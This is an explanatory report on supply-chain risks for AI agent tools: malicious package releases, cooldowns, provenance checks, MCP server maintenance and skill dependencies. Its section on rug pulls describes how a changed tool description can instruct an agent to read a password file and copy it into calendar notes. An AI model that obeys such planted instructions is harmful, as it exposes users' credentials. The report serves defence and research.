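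In February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a particular secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins. Part of the malicious code was disguised as test files, and the script that activated it was in the published release but not in the public repository. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while investigating why logins were taking about half a second too long, and he disclosed it on 29 March. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux distributions but not most production systems.

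XZ Utils would have looked healthy at the time, with frequent commits, recent releases and a second maintainer doing much of the work. By Avelino and colleagues' measures, a project survives by gaining a new core developer. A package can therefore score well on maintenance even if its maintainer is malicious.

The attack had a precedent. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) describes how the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package, unknowingly handed it to a malicious developer in 2018. The new maintainer added code to steal cryptocurrency. In that case, too, the project would have seemed to be recovering.

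Both attacks are also a reason to choose well-staffed projects, because the attackers offered help to people who needed it. When a project has several established maintainers, they have less reason to hand control to a stranger, and more people might notice a strange file. An owner should look more closely at a project after a sudden change of maintainer, even when the change improves the project's score.

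### How well maintained are MCP servers?

An MCP server also needs a maintainer. If its developer leaves, nobody will replace an abandoned dependency or publish a release that uses the fixed version of package A.

Guo and colleagues provide the most direct figures on upkeep. Of the 8,060 servers they studied in 2025, 40.9% had been updated within the past 90 days, 37.2% had last been updated between 90 days and a year earlier, and 21.9% had been inactive for more than a year. They had already discarded more than half of the 16,950 servers in their raw data as placeholders, inactive copies and other low-value projects.

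The 21.9% figure can't be right for servers written for MCP. The protocol came out on 25 November 2024, less than ten months before Guo and colleagues finished collecting data on 12 September 2025. Their rules should also have removed projects whose last commit was more than a year old. Some of the listings may have pointed to older, unrelated projects, or the dates may have been wrong. The 40.9% figure is more plausible but not very informative, because many of the servers were only a few months old and their latest update may have been part of their initial development.

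*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 148,919 GitHub repositories related to MCP, including many that use the protocol but aren't servers. Only 33,319 (22%) passed a light test to exclude toy projects, which required code, activity since the start of 2025, and at least three stars, three contributors or 50 commits. Only 3,703 met all three thresholds for stars, contributors and commits. Most MCP repositories evidently have few users and few people working on them, though those that failed the test aren't necessarily abandoned.

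The more established servers look healthier. Chidambaram and colleagues describe a study by M. M. Hasan and others of 1,899 open-source servers, which had more commits per week than traditional open-source projects and similar code quality problems. They also cite Toeppe and others, who found a median of four active contributors in 2,297 repositories they had verified as working MCP software. Both samples probably favour better projects.

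Whether a server still runs is another sign of upkeep. *MCPEvol-Bench* downloaded 1,461 servers from npm and had 515 (35%) left after removing those it could not deploy. Some of the removed servers may have needed an account or key that the researchers lacked, so the other two-thirds were not necessarily all broken.

Nobody has yet published a reliable abandonment rate for MCP servers. Tounoussi and colleagues have collected commits, issues and pull requests that could be used to calculate one, and they list maintenance among the topics their data could help researchers study. They gathered issues and pull requests only for servers with at least ten stars, 13,966 of their 78,302 candidates, so a rate based on those records would leave out the least popular servers.

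MALTA would not work well on these servers yet. Its two periods cover 42 months, but the protocol is only two years old. A server whose first commit came within the last 18 months has no baseline, so *D* is automatically 1 and one recent commit is enough for a high activity score. A developer could write a server in a week, ignore it for a year, then correct one line and score almost full marks. For now, an agent's owner will learn more by reading the server's recent issues and checking whether its developer answered them.

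## Delay new releases and check where they came from

A well-maintained package can become dangerous within minutes if someone steals the account or key its maintainers use to publish it. Many developers therefore wait before installing a new release so that others have time to examine it. Some also check for evidence that the release came from the project's usual build system.

The case for waiting depends on how risk changes as a release ages. An ordinary version collects advisories as people find its flaws. A malicious release is most dangerous in its first hours, before anyone notices it, and new users can't install it once the registry removes it. The newest version of a package therefore has the fewest known flaws but is the most likely to contain undiscovered malware.

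In September 2025, an attacker tricked an npm maintainer into giving up their login details and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other packages. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, these packages have more than two billion weekly downloads in total, and the malicious versions were available for roughly two hours. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) reports that half of the organisations it examined had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. This doesn't show how many of their packages were that new, but a single malicious package can be enough to compromise an organisation.

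### The axios compromise

The attack on axios, the JavaScript package for making web requests, began about two weeks before the malicious releases of 31 March 2026. Solar Designer (2026), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, quotes the lead maintainer, Jason Saayman, on how it happened. Someone posing as the founder of a real company invited Saayman to a convincing Slack workspace with channels, company branding and fake staff profiles. A video meeting followed with what seemed to be several people, and during it a message appeared that something on Saayman's computer was out of date. Saayman installed the missing item, which was malware that gave the attackers remote control of the computer and access to the npm account.

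| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 March, 05:57 | A new package called plain-crypto-js appears on npm. |
| 31 March, 00:21 | The attackers publish axios 1.14.1, which installs a later version of plain-crypto-js containing the malware. |
| About 01:00 | They publish axios 0.30.4 with the same addition. Outsiders notice and post warnings on GitHub, which the attackers delete. |
| 01:38 | Another maintainer proposes marking the versions as deprecated, alerts the community to the deleted warnings and contacts npm. |
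| 03:15 | npm removes both versions of axios. |
| 03:29 | npm removes plain-crypto-js. |

Version 1.14.1 was available for 2 hours and 54 minutes. The attackers probably published a second version because some projects still use the older 0.30 line, and a range such as `^0.30.0` would never accept 1.14.1. They may have put plain-crypto-js on npm a day early so it would not look brand new.

Datadog Security Labs' *axios npm supply chain compromise* explains that the second maintainer could not remove the stolen account's access or stop the attackers from undoing repairs, because the stolen account had higher permissions. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* attributes the attack to UNC1069, a North Korean group.

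Other attackers have used the same approach since. Willison (2026), in *5 posts tagged "dependency-cooldowns"*, quotes a September warning from the team that protects the Rust package registry. Attackers were inviting well-known Rust developers to video calls about a job or project, then persuading them to install something, such as a missing audio codec. The trick had already led to malicious releases in August.

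Axios has over 100 million downloads a week, and 174,000 other npm packages depend on it. Starting an MCP server afresh with `npx` during those three hours could have installed the malware if the server used one of those packages.

### How a cooldown works

A cooldown changes which version an installer chooses. Without one, the installer normally takes the newest version that the project's range accepts. With a cooldown of length *d*, it takes the newest accepted version for which

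current time − release time ≥ *d*

Suppose a server accepted any axios version in the range `^1.14.0` and its owner installed it at 02:00 on 31 March with a one-day cooldown. Version 1.14.1 was less than two hours old, so the installer would have chosen an earlier version, which did not depend on plain-crypto-js. npm removed 1.14.1 before it was a day old. Datadog Security Labs calculates that even a 12-hour cooldown would have been long enough.

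Most of the main package managers added this feature within a few months. For JavaScript, Willison lists pnpm and Yarn in September 2025, Bun in October, Deno in December and npm in February 2026. For Python, uv began accepting a delay such as seven days in December 2025, and pip did the same in April 2026. Earlier versions of both could only exclude releases published after a fixed date.

Some tools now apply a cooldown by default. Kochan's *pnpm 11.0* announced a one-day default, and GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* announced a three-day default for Dependabot's routine updates in July 2026. Dependabot still proposes security fixes immediately, and pnpm's command for repairing known vulnerabilities exempts the fixed versions from the delay.

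npm's own cooldown is off by default, according to blog.stephane-robert.info. This matters for agent tools because `npx` is part of npm. An owner can turn the cooldown on by adding the line `min-release-age=7` to npm's configuration file, which sets a delay of seven days.

It is best to set the cooldown in the user's own configuration, not only in a project's. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* (2026), Cal Paterson, a programmer, points out that a single `pip install litellm` typed outside a project would have bypassed that project's cooldown. Agents install many packages this way. In *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, Adebayo (2026) reports research by Bloom Security in which agents installed about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and up to about 350 on a developer's. Bloom sells protection against this risk, and Adebayo does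 not explain how the company chose the organisations it studied.

A cooldown can also be loose or strict. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, explains that pnpm's default is loose, so if every acceptable version is too new, pnpm installs a new one anyway. Since version 11.1.3, if the user sets a cooldown explicitly, it is strict, and the installation fails instead. Explicitly setting the cooldown to one day, which is already the default, therefore gives better protection than leaving it unset.

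### Who chose a cooldown before it became the default

Tanaka and colleagues studied who used Dependabot's cooldown while it was still optional. From the 10,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, they selected the 1,462 that were active and had a valid Dependabot configuration. Of these, 135 (9.2%) adopted the cooldown between July 2025, when it became generally available, and the end of April 2026. The largest monthly increases came in March and April, around the time of the LiteLLM and axios attacks, though the researchers did not test whether the attacks caused the increases.

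Two of the researchers read the commits and discussions behind each adoption. They found a motive for 92 of the 135, and 83 of these involved security. In at least 43 cases, the developers were responding to a warning from a program such as zizmor, which checks configuration files for security problems. Many projects may therefore have adopted a cooldown mainly to clear a warning.

Of the projects that set a general delay, 64.3% chose seven days, perhaps partly because zizmor warns by default about delays shorter than a week. Tanaka and colleagues stress that the setting's popularity isn't evidence that seven days is best. After reviewing 21 well-known incidents, GitHub chose a three-day delay, reasoning that it would outlast most malicious releases without holding back updates longer than necessary.

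Every repository still had its cooldown at the end of the study. Three had removed it while investigating why Dependabot had stopped proposing updates, but later restored it. A few projects exempted particular packages, either because their own organisation maintained them or because the projects wanted fixes quickly, as with cryptographic libraries.

### Trusted publishing and provenance

Traditionally, anyone with a maintainer's password or publishing token can upload a release from any computer. With trusted publishing, a maintainer instead registers one of the project's automated workflows with the registry. When that workflow runs, the service hosting it issues a short-lived proof of identity, and the registry accepts the upload if the proof matches the registered workflow. The project then doesn't need a long-lived publishing key like the one the LiteLLM attackers stole.

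Provenance is a signed record of the source code and build process that produced a release. On npm and PyPI, the signing certificate names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or tag. The certificate is valid only briefly, so there is no permanent signing key to steal. Anyone can use the record to check that a package came from a particular workflow instead of someone's laptop.

Neither shows that the code is harmless. If attackers take over the workflow, their release will have the usual evidence of where it came from. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers published through the projects' own trusted publishers.

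Trusted publishing also doesn't stop manual uploads unless the project forbids them. Axios had used it for earlier releases, but the attackers could still publish from Saayman's account. Their releases lacked the evidence that earlier ones had, which a package manager can detect.

Kochan, in *pnpm 10.21*, introduced an optional rule that does so, called `no-downgrade`. In pnpm 10, a release has an evidence rank *E* of 2 if it came from a trusted publisher, 1 if it has only provenance and 0 if it has neither. pnpm refuses to install version *v* if

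*E*(*v*) < max *E*(*u*)

where *u* stands for every version of the package published before *v*. (For a stable version, pnpm ignores earlier test releases.) Some earlier axios releases had a rank of 2, while both malicious versions had a rank of 0, so pnpm would have refused them.

### Testing both checks on past attacks

Santos-Grueiro tested the two methods on 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026, ten on npm and two on PyPI, including the LiteLLM and axios attacks. The attackers used stolen accounts or publishing tokens to publish 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. Registries have deleted these releases, so Santos-Grueiro reconstructed their details from advisories and post-mortems, then worked out which ones each method would have kept out.

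The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. Of those with a known removal time, the longest-lived lasted 2.5 days.

| Method | Malicious releases kept out, of 41 |
|---|---|
| `no-downgrade` rule | 17 |
| Strict one-day cooldown | 36 |
| Strict seven-day cooldown | 40 |
| Strict one-day cooldown and `no-downgrade` rule | 41 |

The one release missing from the seven-day result has no known removal time, so it may also have been removed within a week. The last row follows from Santos-Grueiro's finding that the rule flags all five releases that the one-day cooldown misses. But those five come from two incidents, involving @rspack/core and eslint-config-prettier, and Santos-Grueiro had to infer that the malicious releases in both had no provenance. The perfect combined result is therefore less certain than the 36 for the cooldown alone.

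The rule did poorly because it needs earlier evidence to compare with. Only five of the 12 incidents involved packages that had published any, and the rule flagged malicious releases in all five. Santos-Grueiro also examined 1,654 npm packages that attackers had compromised since 2023. Only 289 (17.5%) had earlier evidence. Two large campaigns account for about half of those, so the share could be quite different in future. Among npm packages that release regularly, 51.4% of a sample of popular packages had provenance, compared with 25.9% of a random sample. The rule is therefore less likely to help with the obscure packages that many agent tools contain.

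Attackers could also learn to satisfy the rule. It checks only whether provenance exists, so they could have passed it for 13 of the 17 releases by building them in their own repository. For the two axios releases, they could have used the stolen account to register a different trusted publisher. Santos-Grueiro concludes that attackers already had the access needed to pass the rule for 15 of the 17, all except two releases of ultralytics, a Python package.

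The sample includes only discovered attacks, because a malicious release that nobody has noticed has no advisory or removal time. If ten such releases existed besides the 41 in the sample, a one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of 51, or 71% instead of 88%. The sample also leaves out attacks by a project's own maintainer, such as the XZ Utils backdoor, which went undiscovered for about a month.

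Even among discovered attacks, the 12 incidents may have been caught unusually quickly, because they include some of npm's most popular packages, which many people watch. In Santos-Grueiro's larger collection of 4,229 malicious npm versions, 76% had an advisory within a day of release and 83% within a week. The registry has often removed a release before its advisory appears, so a week's delay would probably have protected users from more than 83% of these versions. It may still miss a noticeable share of attacks on less popular packages.

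### The security fix that pnpm refuses

The `no-downgrade` rule can also block harmless releases. Santos-Grueiro tried to install the latest versions of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages with the rule turned on, and 16 (1.6%) failed. Among 997 recently updated packages, 76 (7.6%) failed. pnpm 10 stops the whole installation if it refuses one dependency, so a package that a server's owner has never heard of could block their installation.

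Fourteen of the 16 popular failures came from one release of semver, a package that compares version numbers and has about a billion downloads a week. In June 2023, its maintainers fixed a vulnerability and released the fix as version 7.5.2, with provenance. In July, a maintainer copied the fix to the older 6.x line by hand and released it as 6.3.1, without provenance. pnpm compares releases in order of publication, so it flags 6.3.1 for lacking the provenance that 7.5.2 had and warns of a "possible package takeover". Anyone who needs the 6.x line can't install the fixed version without making an exception to the rule. Of 4,516 public repositories that use the rule, 994 have made an exception for 6.3.1.

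A pnpm user suggested comparing each release only with earlier ones on the same release line. That would let semver 6.3.1 through, but it would also let through the malicious axios 0.30.4, because the axios maintainers had published the previous release on that line, 0.30.3, from the same account and also without provenance. The account's email address had changed by the time 0.30.4 was published, but attackers who control an account can leave the address unchanged.

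A better solution for most users is to apply the rule only to recent releases, which pnpm allows through a separate age limit. With a limit of 30 days, none of the popular installations failed, and failures among the recently updated packages fell from 77 to 19 in runs on the same day. The rule would still have covered 16 of the 17 malicious releases it flagged without the limit. The age limit has to be longer than the cooldown, or the rule will have almost nothing to check. Of 588 repositories that set both, 157 had an age limit that was no longer than the cooldown.

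### Applying both checks to package C

The latest version of the calendar server's package C has been public for six hours. With a one-day cooldown, a fresh installation would use the previous version for another 18 hours, if the server's version range allows it. A seven-day cooldown would extend that to almost a week.

Santos-Grueiro's sample gives a rough idea of how much a delay helps. At least half of the malicious releases were gone within 3.1 hours, so C has already outlasted the typical one. After a day, at most 5 of the 41 were still online. If one new release in 10,000 were malicious (an invented figure) and the sample were typical, the chance that a release was malicious would fall to about one in 82,000 once it had stayed online for a day. That would not make an attack designed to stay hidden any less likely.

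The owner can also check how C was published. If earlier versions came from a trusted publisher and this one has no evidence that it did, the owner has good reason to refuse it and ask the maintainers whether they made the release. Somebody may have published it by hand in a hurry, as with semver. If C has the same evidence as before, a stolen token is less likely, but attackers could still have taken over the build system. If C has never had provenance or a trusted publisher, this check doesn't help, and the owner can rely only on the cooldown.

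Neither check prevents the owner from repairing package A. Version 2.6.0 is a month old, and any earlier version that fixed the flaw is older, so all of them would pass a seven-day cooldown. Package B would also pass, because it has had no release for five years. A cooldown would be especially useful if a new version of B appeared, because the release could come from a returning maintainer or from someone who has taken over the account.

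### Attackers who wait

An attacker who knows that users wait a week could write malware that does nothing for the first eight days. Datadog Security Labs expects patient attackers to do this as cooldowns spread, and says malicious code that doesn't run during installation already takes longer to discover. GitHub says a cooldown does little against sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system.

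Malware that delays its activation is still publicly available for those eight days, and scanners can read a package's code without waiting for it to run. Some also compare the package with its public source code and report differences. The project's real maintainers have more time to notice a release they did not make. Waiting to install new releases therefore makes attacks riskier for the attacker, though a well-hidden backdoor could still go undetected.

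William Woodruff, the programmer whose 2025 essay made cooldowns popular, estimates that they reduce exposure by 80 to 90%, but he does not present them as a complete defence. His estimate, reported in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026), is based on ten prominent attacks, most of which were detected in less than a week. It agrees with Santos-Grueiro's 88% for a single day, but both figures come from well-known attacks.

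### A flaw in trusted publishing

In October 2026, Adebayo described a weakness that Bloom Security had found in npm's trusted publishing. When a maintainer registered a workflow, npm identified the repository by its name instead of its permanent ID. Names on GitHub can become available when their owners change or delete an account. Someone who claimed an old name could then create a repository that npm would trust, without stealing any credentials.

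Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads in total. That averages roughly 7,000 lifetime downloads per package, so most were obscure. But agents install obscure packages too, and Bloom says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of them. GitHub, which owns npm, fixed the flaw on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it. Adebayo does not report any attacks that used the flaw.

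The `no-downgrade` rule would not have helped here, because npm would have treated a malicious release as coming from a trusted publisher. A cooldown would have worked as usual, since it doesn't depend on how a release was published. This is another reason to treat the cooldown as the main protection and the evidence as an extra check.

### The free-rider objection

Paterson objects mainly on moral grounds, arguing that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers. If a release is malicious, those who didn't know about cooldowns lose their passwords, the community notices, and the registry removes the release before it reaches anyone who waited. Paterson thinks cooldowns may serve individuals fairly well but are a bad way to run a whole ecosystem.

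If waiting worked only because other people installed malware first, it would also stop working once everybody waited. Woodruff answers both points by arguing that cooldown users mostly rely on security companies, which scan new releases as soon as they appear and gain publicity by finding malware first. These companies would keep scanning even if nobody installed a release for a week. Woodruff also doubts that everyone will wait, because some people will always want the newest version.

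The axios attack supports Woodruff's argument. Outsiders detected it about 40 minutes after the first malicious release, and an employee of StepSecurity, a company that protects build systems, reported both versions to npm. LiteLLM is a less convincing example. In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, a forum discussion that carlana started about the essay, Woodruff names it among the attacks that scanning companies detected. But the FutureSearch engineer found the malware because it had frozen a laptop, so at least one of its discoverers was a victim.

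Paterson replied in the same discussion that if scanners can find malware without victims, there is no reason to have any. People who happened to run `pip install litellm` at the wrong moment did not choose to take a higher risk. A company can wait two weeks while hobbyists install the same package on the first day, and the hobbyists' losses help nobody. This is convincing, but it supports protecting more people, not giving up cooldowns in the meantime. A tool owner who installs releases immediately doesn't make anyone else noticeably safer.

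### Holding back releases for everyone

Paterson proposes that registries hold each new release for a few days before anyone can install it in the ordinary way. During that time, security companies could scan it, the registry could publish the exact changes, and volunteers could try it out. The registry would also notify all the project's maintainers. In the axios case, this could have alerted the other maintainers to a release that none of them had made, although the attackers were able to delete warnings on GitHub.

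This arrangement is called an upload queue. Debian already does something similar, normally holding a new package version for 2 to 10 days before moving it into the "testing" distribution. A queue would protect people who have never heard of cooldowns, as well as agents that install packages outside any project. It would also make stolen publishing keys less useful, because a thief could no longer reach users within minutes.

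The main difficulty is that a delay would also hold back security fixes. Someone would have to decide which releases could skip the delay, and attackers would try to pass off their own releases as urgent repairs. Readers of Brockmeier's article disagreed about how serious this is. One suggested letting a release through quickly if it came with a vulnerability report, which would draw attention that an attacker might not want. Another replied that anyone can get such a report issued. A third complained that developers who maintain several connected packages would have to wait for each one in turn before they could use their own changes.

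Woodruff agrees that a queue is the better design but thinks it would be much harder to introduce. Registries such as PyPI let anyone publish and make each release available immediately, and their staff would have to judge exceptions. Paterson suggests charging companies for faster review and notes that Debian has managed its queue for decades on a small budget. Debian, however, accepts packages from a limited group of approved developers. As of April 2026, PyPI and similar registries had not announced plans for a queue.

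Registries can take smaller steps. npm already lets a project refuse uploads made with a publishing token. Santos-Grueiro calculates that this setting would have stopped the 20 of the 41 malicious releases that attackers published with only a stolen token. It would not have stopped the other 21, because those attackers had taken over a maintainer's account and could have changed the setting. Santos-Grueiro therefore recommends that registries delay such changes and record them publicly, so that users have time to react.

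Paterson thinks the case for a queue is even stronger for agent skills, because a text file of instructions can now direct a program much as code does. The cooldowns in npm and pip do not cover a skill that somebody copies from a website. Paterson is building a public collection of instructions written by AI agents. Moderators check each upload for attacks, and the agent's owner also has to approve it, in case the agent has included a password or key.

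## Assess the whole tool, beyond its packages

All the methods so far begin with a list of packages and their versions. For an ordinary program, that list covers most of the third-party code. An agent also depends on the servers that offer its tools, the tool descriptions given to the model, and skills that may refer to other skills and services. Researchers who study agent tools argue that an owner can keep every package healthy and still know little about these other dependencies.

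### Servers missing from the files that scanners read

A scanner can find a JavaScript project's packages because developers always list them in a file called `package.json`. AI applications have no fixed name for their list of MCP servers. Majeed and colleagues found that the most common name, `mcp.json`, accounts for only 30.7% of the applications they studied that keep the list in a file. Nearly a quarter of all the applications they studied keep at least some of the list in a database, sometimes inside the user's web browser. A few keep no list and have the server's address in their own code. A company could search its computers for text that these files often contain, such as `mcpServers`, but it would miss the databases.

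The lack of a separate vulnerability database for MCP servers matters less when a server comes as a package, since scanners can find flaws like the one in mcp-remote by package name and version. But scanning only a project's lockfile will miss a server that the application starts separately with `npx`, because the lockfile doesn't list it.

The public sites that list servers also have security problems. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, collected 67,057 servers from six of these sites, including npm. Some sites only link to code on GitHub and don't recheck who controls the linked account. As with the npm flaw that Bloom Security found, an attacker may be able to claim an account name that its owner has given up, and the listing will then send new users to the attacker's code. Other listings had setup examples that exposed the developer's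 access token, which an attacker could use to alter the server. A hijacked server could still have only up-to-date packages with no advisories.

### Remote servers

A user who adds a remote server gives the host only a web address, not the name of a package to install. If the calendar server ran remotely, its users could not tell that package A was outdated or that package C was six hours old.

Remote servers now outnumber local ones in the official registry. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted every entry on 14 July 2026 and again on 22 August. The share of servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7%, while the share available only as packages fell from 50.4% to 43.6%. Afsar cautions that two counts don't establish a trend. In a much wider search in November, *Ads for Agents* (2026) found 332,130 servers available only remotely (66%),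 151,497 available only as packages, and 21,129 available both ways. That search included web addresses with "mcp" in their names, so it may have picked up many servers that hardly anyone uses.

A remote server has some security advantages. Its operator can upgrade a package once for every user, and a malicious dependency would run on the operator's computers instead of the user's laptop. But the user can't scan the packages, pin them or apply a cooldown. An attack like the one on LiteLLM could still expose any passwords and data users had given the server. A customer could ask the operator for an SBOM, but it would describe the server only on the day the operator made it.

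Some remote servers don't last long either. Afsar cites a study by Padilla in which 41.6% of the servers found on the internet had disappeared three days later.

### Starting a server and reading its tool definitions

The simplest way to check a whole tool is to start it and see what it offers. Afsar tried this with 400 servers drawn at random from the registry's active npm packages. Each server got one attempt, with no passwords or keys supplied. Of the 400, 195 (48.8%) completed the opening exchange with the client, 53 needed credentials, two had unavailable packages, and the remaining 150 failed. Some of those 150 might have succeeded on a second attempt, but a package scan alone would not have revealed any of the failures.

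The 195 working servers offered 2,766 tools. All had technically valid definitions, but 58.8% had no safety annotations, the optional labels that show an agent whether a tool only reads data or can also destroy it. Developers write these labels themselves, so a tool marked as read-only could still delete files.

A server can also change its tool definitions after the owner has read them, and a remote server can do so without publishing a new version. Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of the 72,606 version records in the official registry, because its format has no place for them. The registry therefore can't show whether a tool's description today matches last month's. Li and Gao, who tested four popular hosts, including Cursor and Claude Desktop, explain that a host fetches the latest definitions when it restarts or when the user turns a server off and on again.

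This allows what security researchers call a rug pull, in which a trustworthy tool turns malicious after people have come to rely on it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that current clients do not alert users when a definition changes. The new definition can do harm even if the tool's code is clean. For instance, the description of the calendar server's `create_event` tool could include an instruction to read a file of passwords first and copy it into the event's notes. Li and Gao report that descriptions alone can lead a model to read credential files.

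An owner can guard against this by saving a hash, or short fingerprint, of each definition's text and reviewing any definition whose hash changes.

### How often registry descriptions change

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) used hashes to measure change across the official registry. Bharti compared 120 saved copies of the registry, covering 19,099 servers, made over 89 days from 30 April to 28 July 2026. For each server, Bharti tracked both the whole registry record, which includes the version number, and the description alone.

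On a typical day, 1.465% of the records changed. If each day's changes fell on servers at random, the share with at least one change after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ ≈ 35.8%

Bharti measured a share of only 11.9%, because the same servers kept changing. The busiest 5% of servers produced 61% of changes, and 75.2% never changed. Only 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days.

Bharti ranked servers by their past description changes and rechecked the top 5%. This caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions changed later. Few servers had any earlier changes to rank them by, and about half of the later changes were in servers that joined the registry after the ranking. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and also checking the whole registry regularly. Checking the whole registry weekly would take about 2,700 checks a day.

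Bharti owns mcpindex.ai, a commercial scanner that checks these descriptions, and so has a financial interest in showing that checks need repeating. Bharti has released the data and code behind the main results, so other people can recompute them. Outsiders can't check the scanner's own figures, though these are unflattering. Of the scanner's 18,543 current verdicts, 747 (4%) concerned a description that was no longer in the registry, and about half of those verdicts were already out of date when the scanner produced them.

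A more important limit for agent owners is that Bharti did not observe the tool definitions that the model reads. These are separate from the registry description, which is a summary of at most 100 characters. A server among the 75.2% could have rewritten all its tools without changing its registry record.

### Tools that behave differently under the same version

A tool's behavior can change even when its definition doesn't. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 tools from 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks, with the servers' versions pinned. Seven of the tools (12%) began to respond differently to the same inputs, three of them after a reinstall at unchanged versions. A reinstall can bring in newer transitive dependencies that a pin on the server doesn't cover, which would explain those three cases. The changes weren't necessarily harmful, since a bug fix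 can also alter a response.

ProbeID is their method for catching such changes. When an owner first approves a tool, the program sends it a set of test inputs and stores the responses, leaving out details that always vary, such as timestamps. Later it picks *m* of the tests at random, runs them again and calculates

distance = (1/*m*) Σ *d*(new response, stored response)

where *d* is 0 for identical responses and at most 1 for very different ones. If the distance is above a set limit, the program refuses to use the tool.

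In an experiment with an agent and maliciously altered tools, this check reduced the number of tasks affected by bad data from 15 to 9 out of 16. Two of the altered tools always passed because none of the stored tests triggered their new behaviour. The check is also less suited to tools that change data. The owner of the calendar server could safely test a tool that lists events, but every test of `create_event` would add an event to the calendar.

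A tool that returns the usual response while secretly copying data would pass as well, as the researchers acknowledge.

### Dependencies hidden in skills

A skill's author can mention a package in an installation command, a script or an ordinary sentence. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the only required fields in the `SKILL.md` file are a name and a description. Authors can add other fields, but some agents may ignore them, and nothing checks that the instructions match the description.

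SkillDepAnalyzer, the program Jia and colleagues built to find these dependencies, first separates a skill's structured header from its instructions and collects every possible dependency from both. It then judges how strong the evidence is. An installation command is enough to count a package as a dependency, but a package named in a sentence counts only if the registry has a package with exactly that name and the surrounding text suggests that the skill needs it. The program sets weaker candidates aside so that a package mentioned in an example doesn't end up in the results.

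It sorts the confirmed dependencies into packages, other skills, and services such as MCP servers. For each package, it looks up the other packages it depends on. For each skill, it finds the matching file, analyses it in the same way, and adds the results. It records the skills it has visited so that it doesn't loop forever when two skills refer to each other. It doesn't trace the dependencies of services. The result is a graph of the skill's direct and indirect dependencies, in a format compatible with ordinary SBOMs.

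To compare the program with ordinary SBOM generators on their 500 hand-labelled skills, the researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported dependencies that are correct) with recall (the share of real dependencies that the program finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For packages, SkillDepAnalyzer scored 0.93, while Microsoft's tool, the highest-scoring SBOM generator, scored 0.58. DeepSeek, a general language model, scored 0.52 on the same task.

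The SBOM generators were at a disadvantage because they were built to read manifests, not prose. On a separate test of 100 skills with several levels of dependencies, SkillDepAnalyzer scored 0.95 overall, so its errors did not seem to accumulate across levels. Its weak point is identifying skills by name, because 58.73% of skills in the full collection shared a name with at least one other, and nearly all of these had different contents. The program uses the repository and file path to tell them apart where it can, but otherwise it may have to choose among similar names.

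### What 1.43 million skills depend on

Jia and colleagues ran the program on 1,434,046 public skills from GitHub, collected in June 2026. They found that 15.48% depended directly on a package, 8.92% on another skill and 22.25% on an outside service. Hardly any had a field for declaring these dependencies.

Skills were exposed to packages mostly through other skills, which accounted for 71.87% of exposures to npm packages and 73.33% of exposures to PyPI packages. In the most extreme case, a skill for designing web pages in the style of Windows 95 named no packages and only three other skills, but those three exposed it to 1,754 packages.

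Cases like that one strongly affect the totals, because a skill that brings in 1,754 packages counts 1,754 times. The median skill with dependencies inherited no packages. The 70% figures therefore describe the packages well but not the typical skill.

The following counts show how often someone reading only the skill's own files would have missed a particular dependency. Rimraf is a common npm package for deleting files. Attackers have published malicious versions of axios and Nx, a build tool.

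| What the skill leads to | Skills affected | Skills that reach it only indirectly |
|---|---|---|
| rimraf | 6,655 | 5,160 (78%) |
| axios | 3,413 | 3,345 (98%) |
| Nx | 81 | 53 (65%) |
| A skill publicly reported as malicious | 194 | 26 (13%) |

The axios figure does not mean that the attack of March 2026 reached 3,413 skills. The malicious versions were available for less than three hours, and a new installation today would normally get a safe version. An agent may also never load the other skill that leads to axios. Jia and colleagues describe their security findings as signals for an audit, not confirmed vulnerabilities. But when they inspected examples by hand, they found installation instructions that named no version. If attackers compromised axios again, someone who followed those instructions before the malicious release was removed could install it.

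The researchers confirmed some dangerous cases. One public repository contained copies of clawhub1, a skill already known to be malicious, and other skills in the repository could lead an agent to it. They reported this to the developers.

### The postmark-mcp server

In September 2025, a small npm package called postmark-mcp began sending copies of its users' emails to a stranger. The package gave agents a tool for sending email through Postmark, an email service for companies. The Hacker News (2025) describes the package as the first malicious MCP server that researchers had found in real use.

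Postmark had written an MCP server and shared its code on GitHub, but had not published it on npm. Somebody else copied the code and published it there under the same name. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) dates the first version to 15 September. Two days later, version 1.0.16 added a single line that put the publisher's address in the BCC field of every email.

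The package had five direct dependencies, all ordinary ones such as the official MCP development kit and Postmark's own library. Checking them could not have revealed the harmful line, which was in the server itself. The usual measures of health would not have flagged the server either, because it had no advisory, the malicious version was the newest, and the publisher was constantly releasing updates. Even after researchers had identified the malware, ReversingLabs' *postmark-mcp*, a security company's scan of version 1.0.18, still gave its vulnerability result as "No known vulnerabilities detected".

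The same scan listed some weaker warning signs. The package was very new, it had one contributor and no link to its source code, and no other packages depended on it. These signs are good reasons to look more closely, but many legitimate MCP servers share them.

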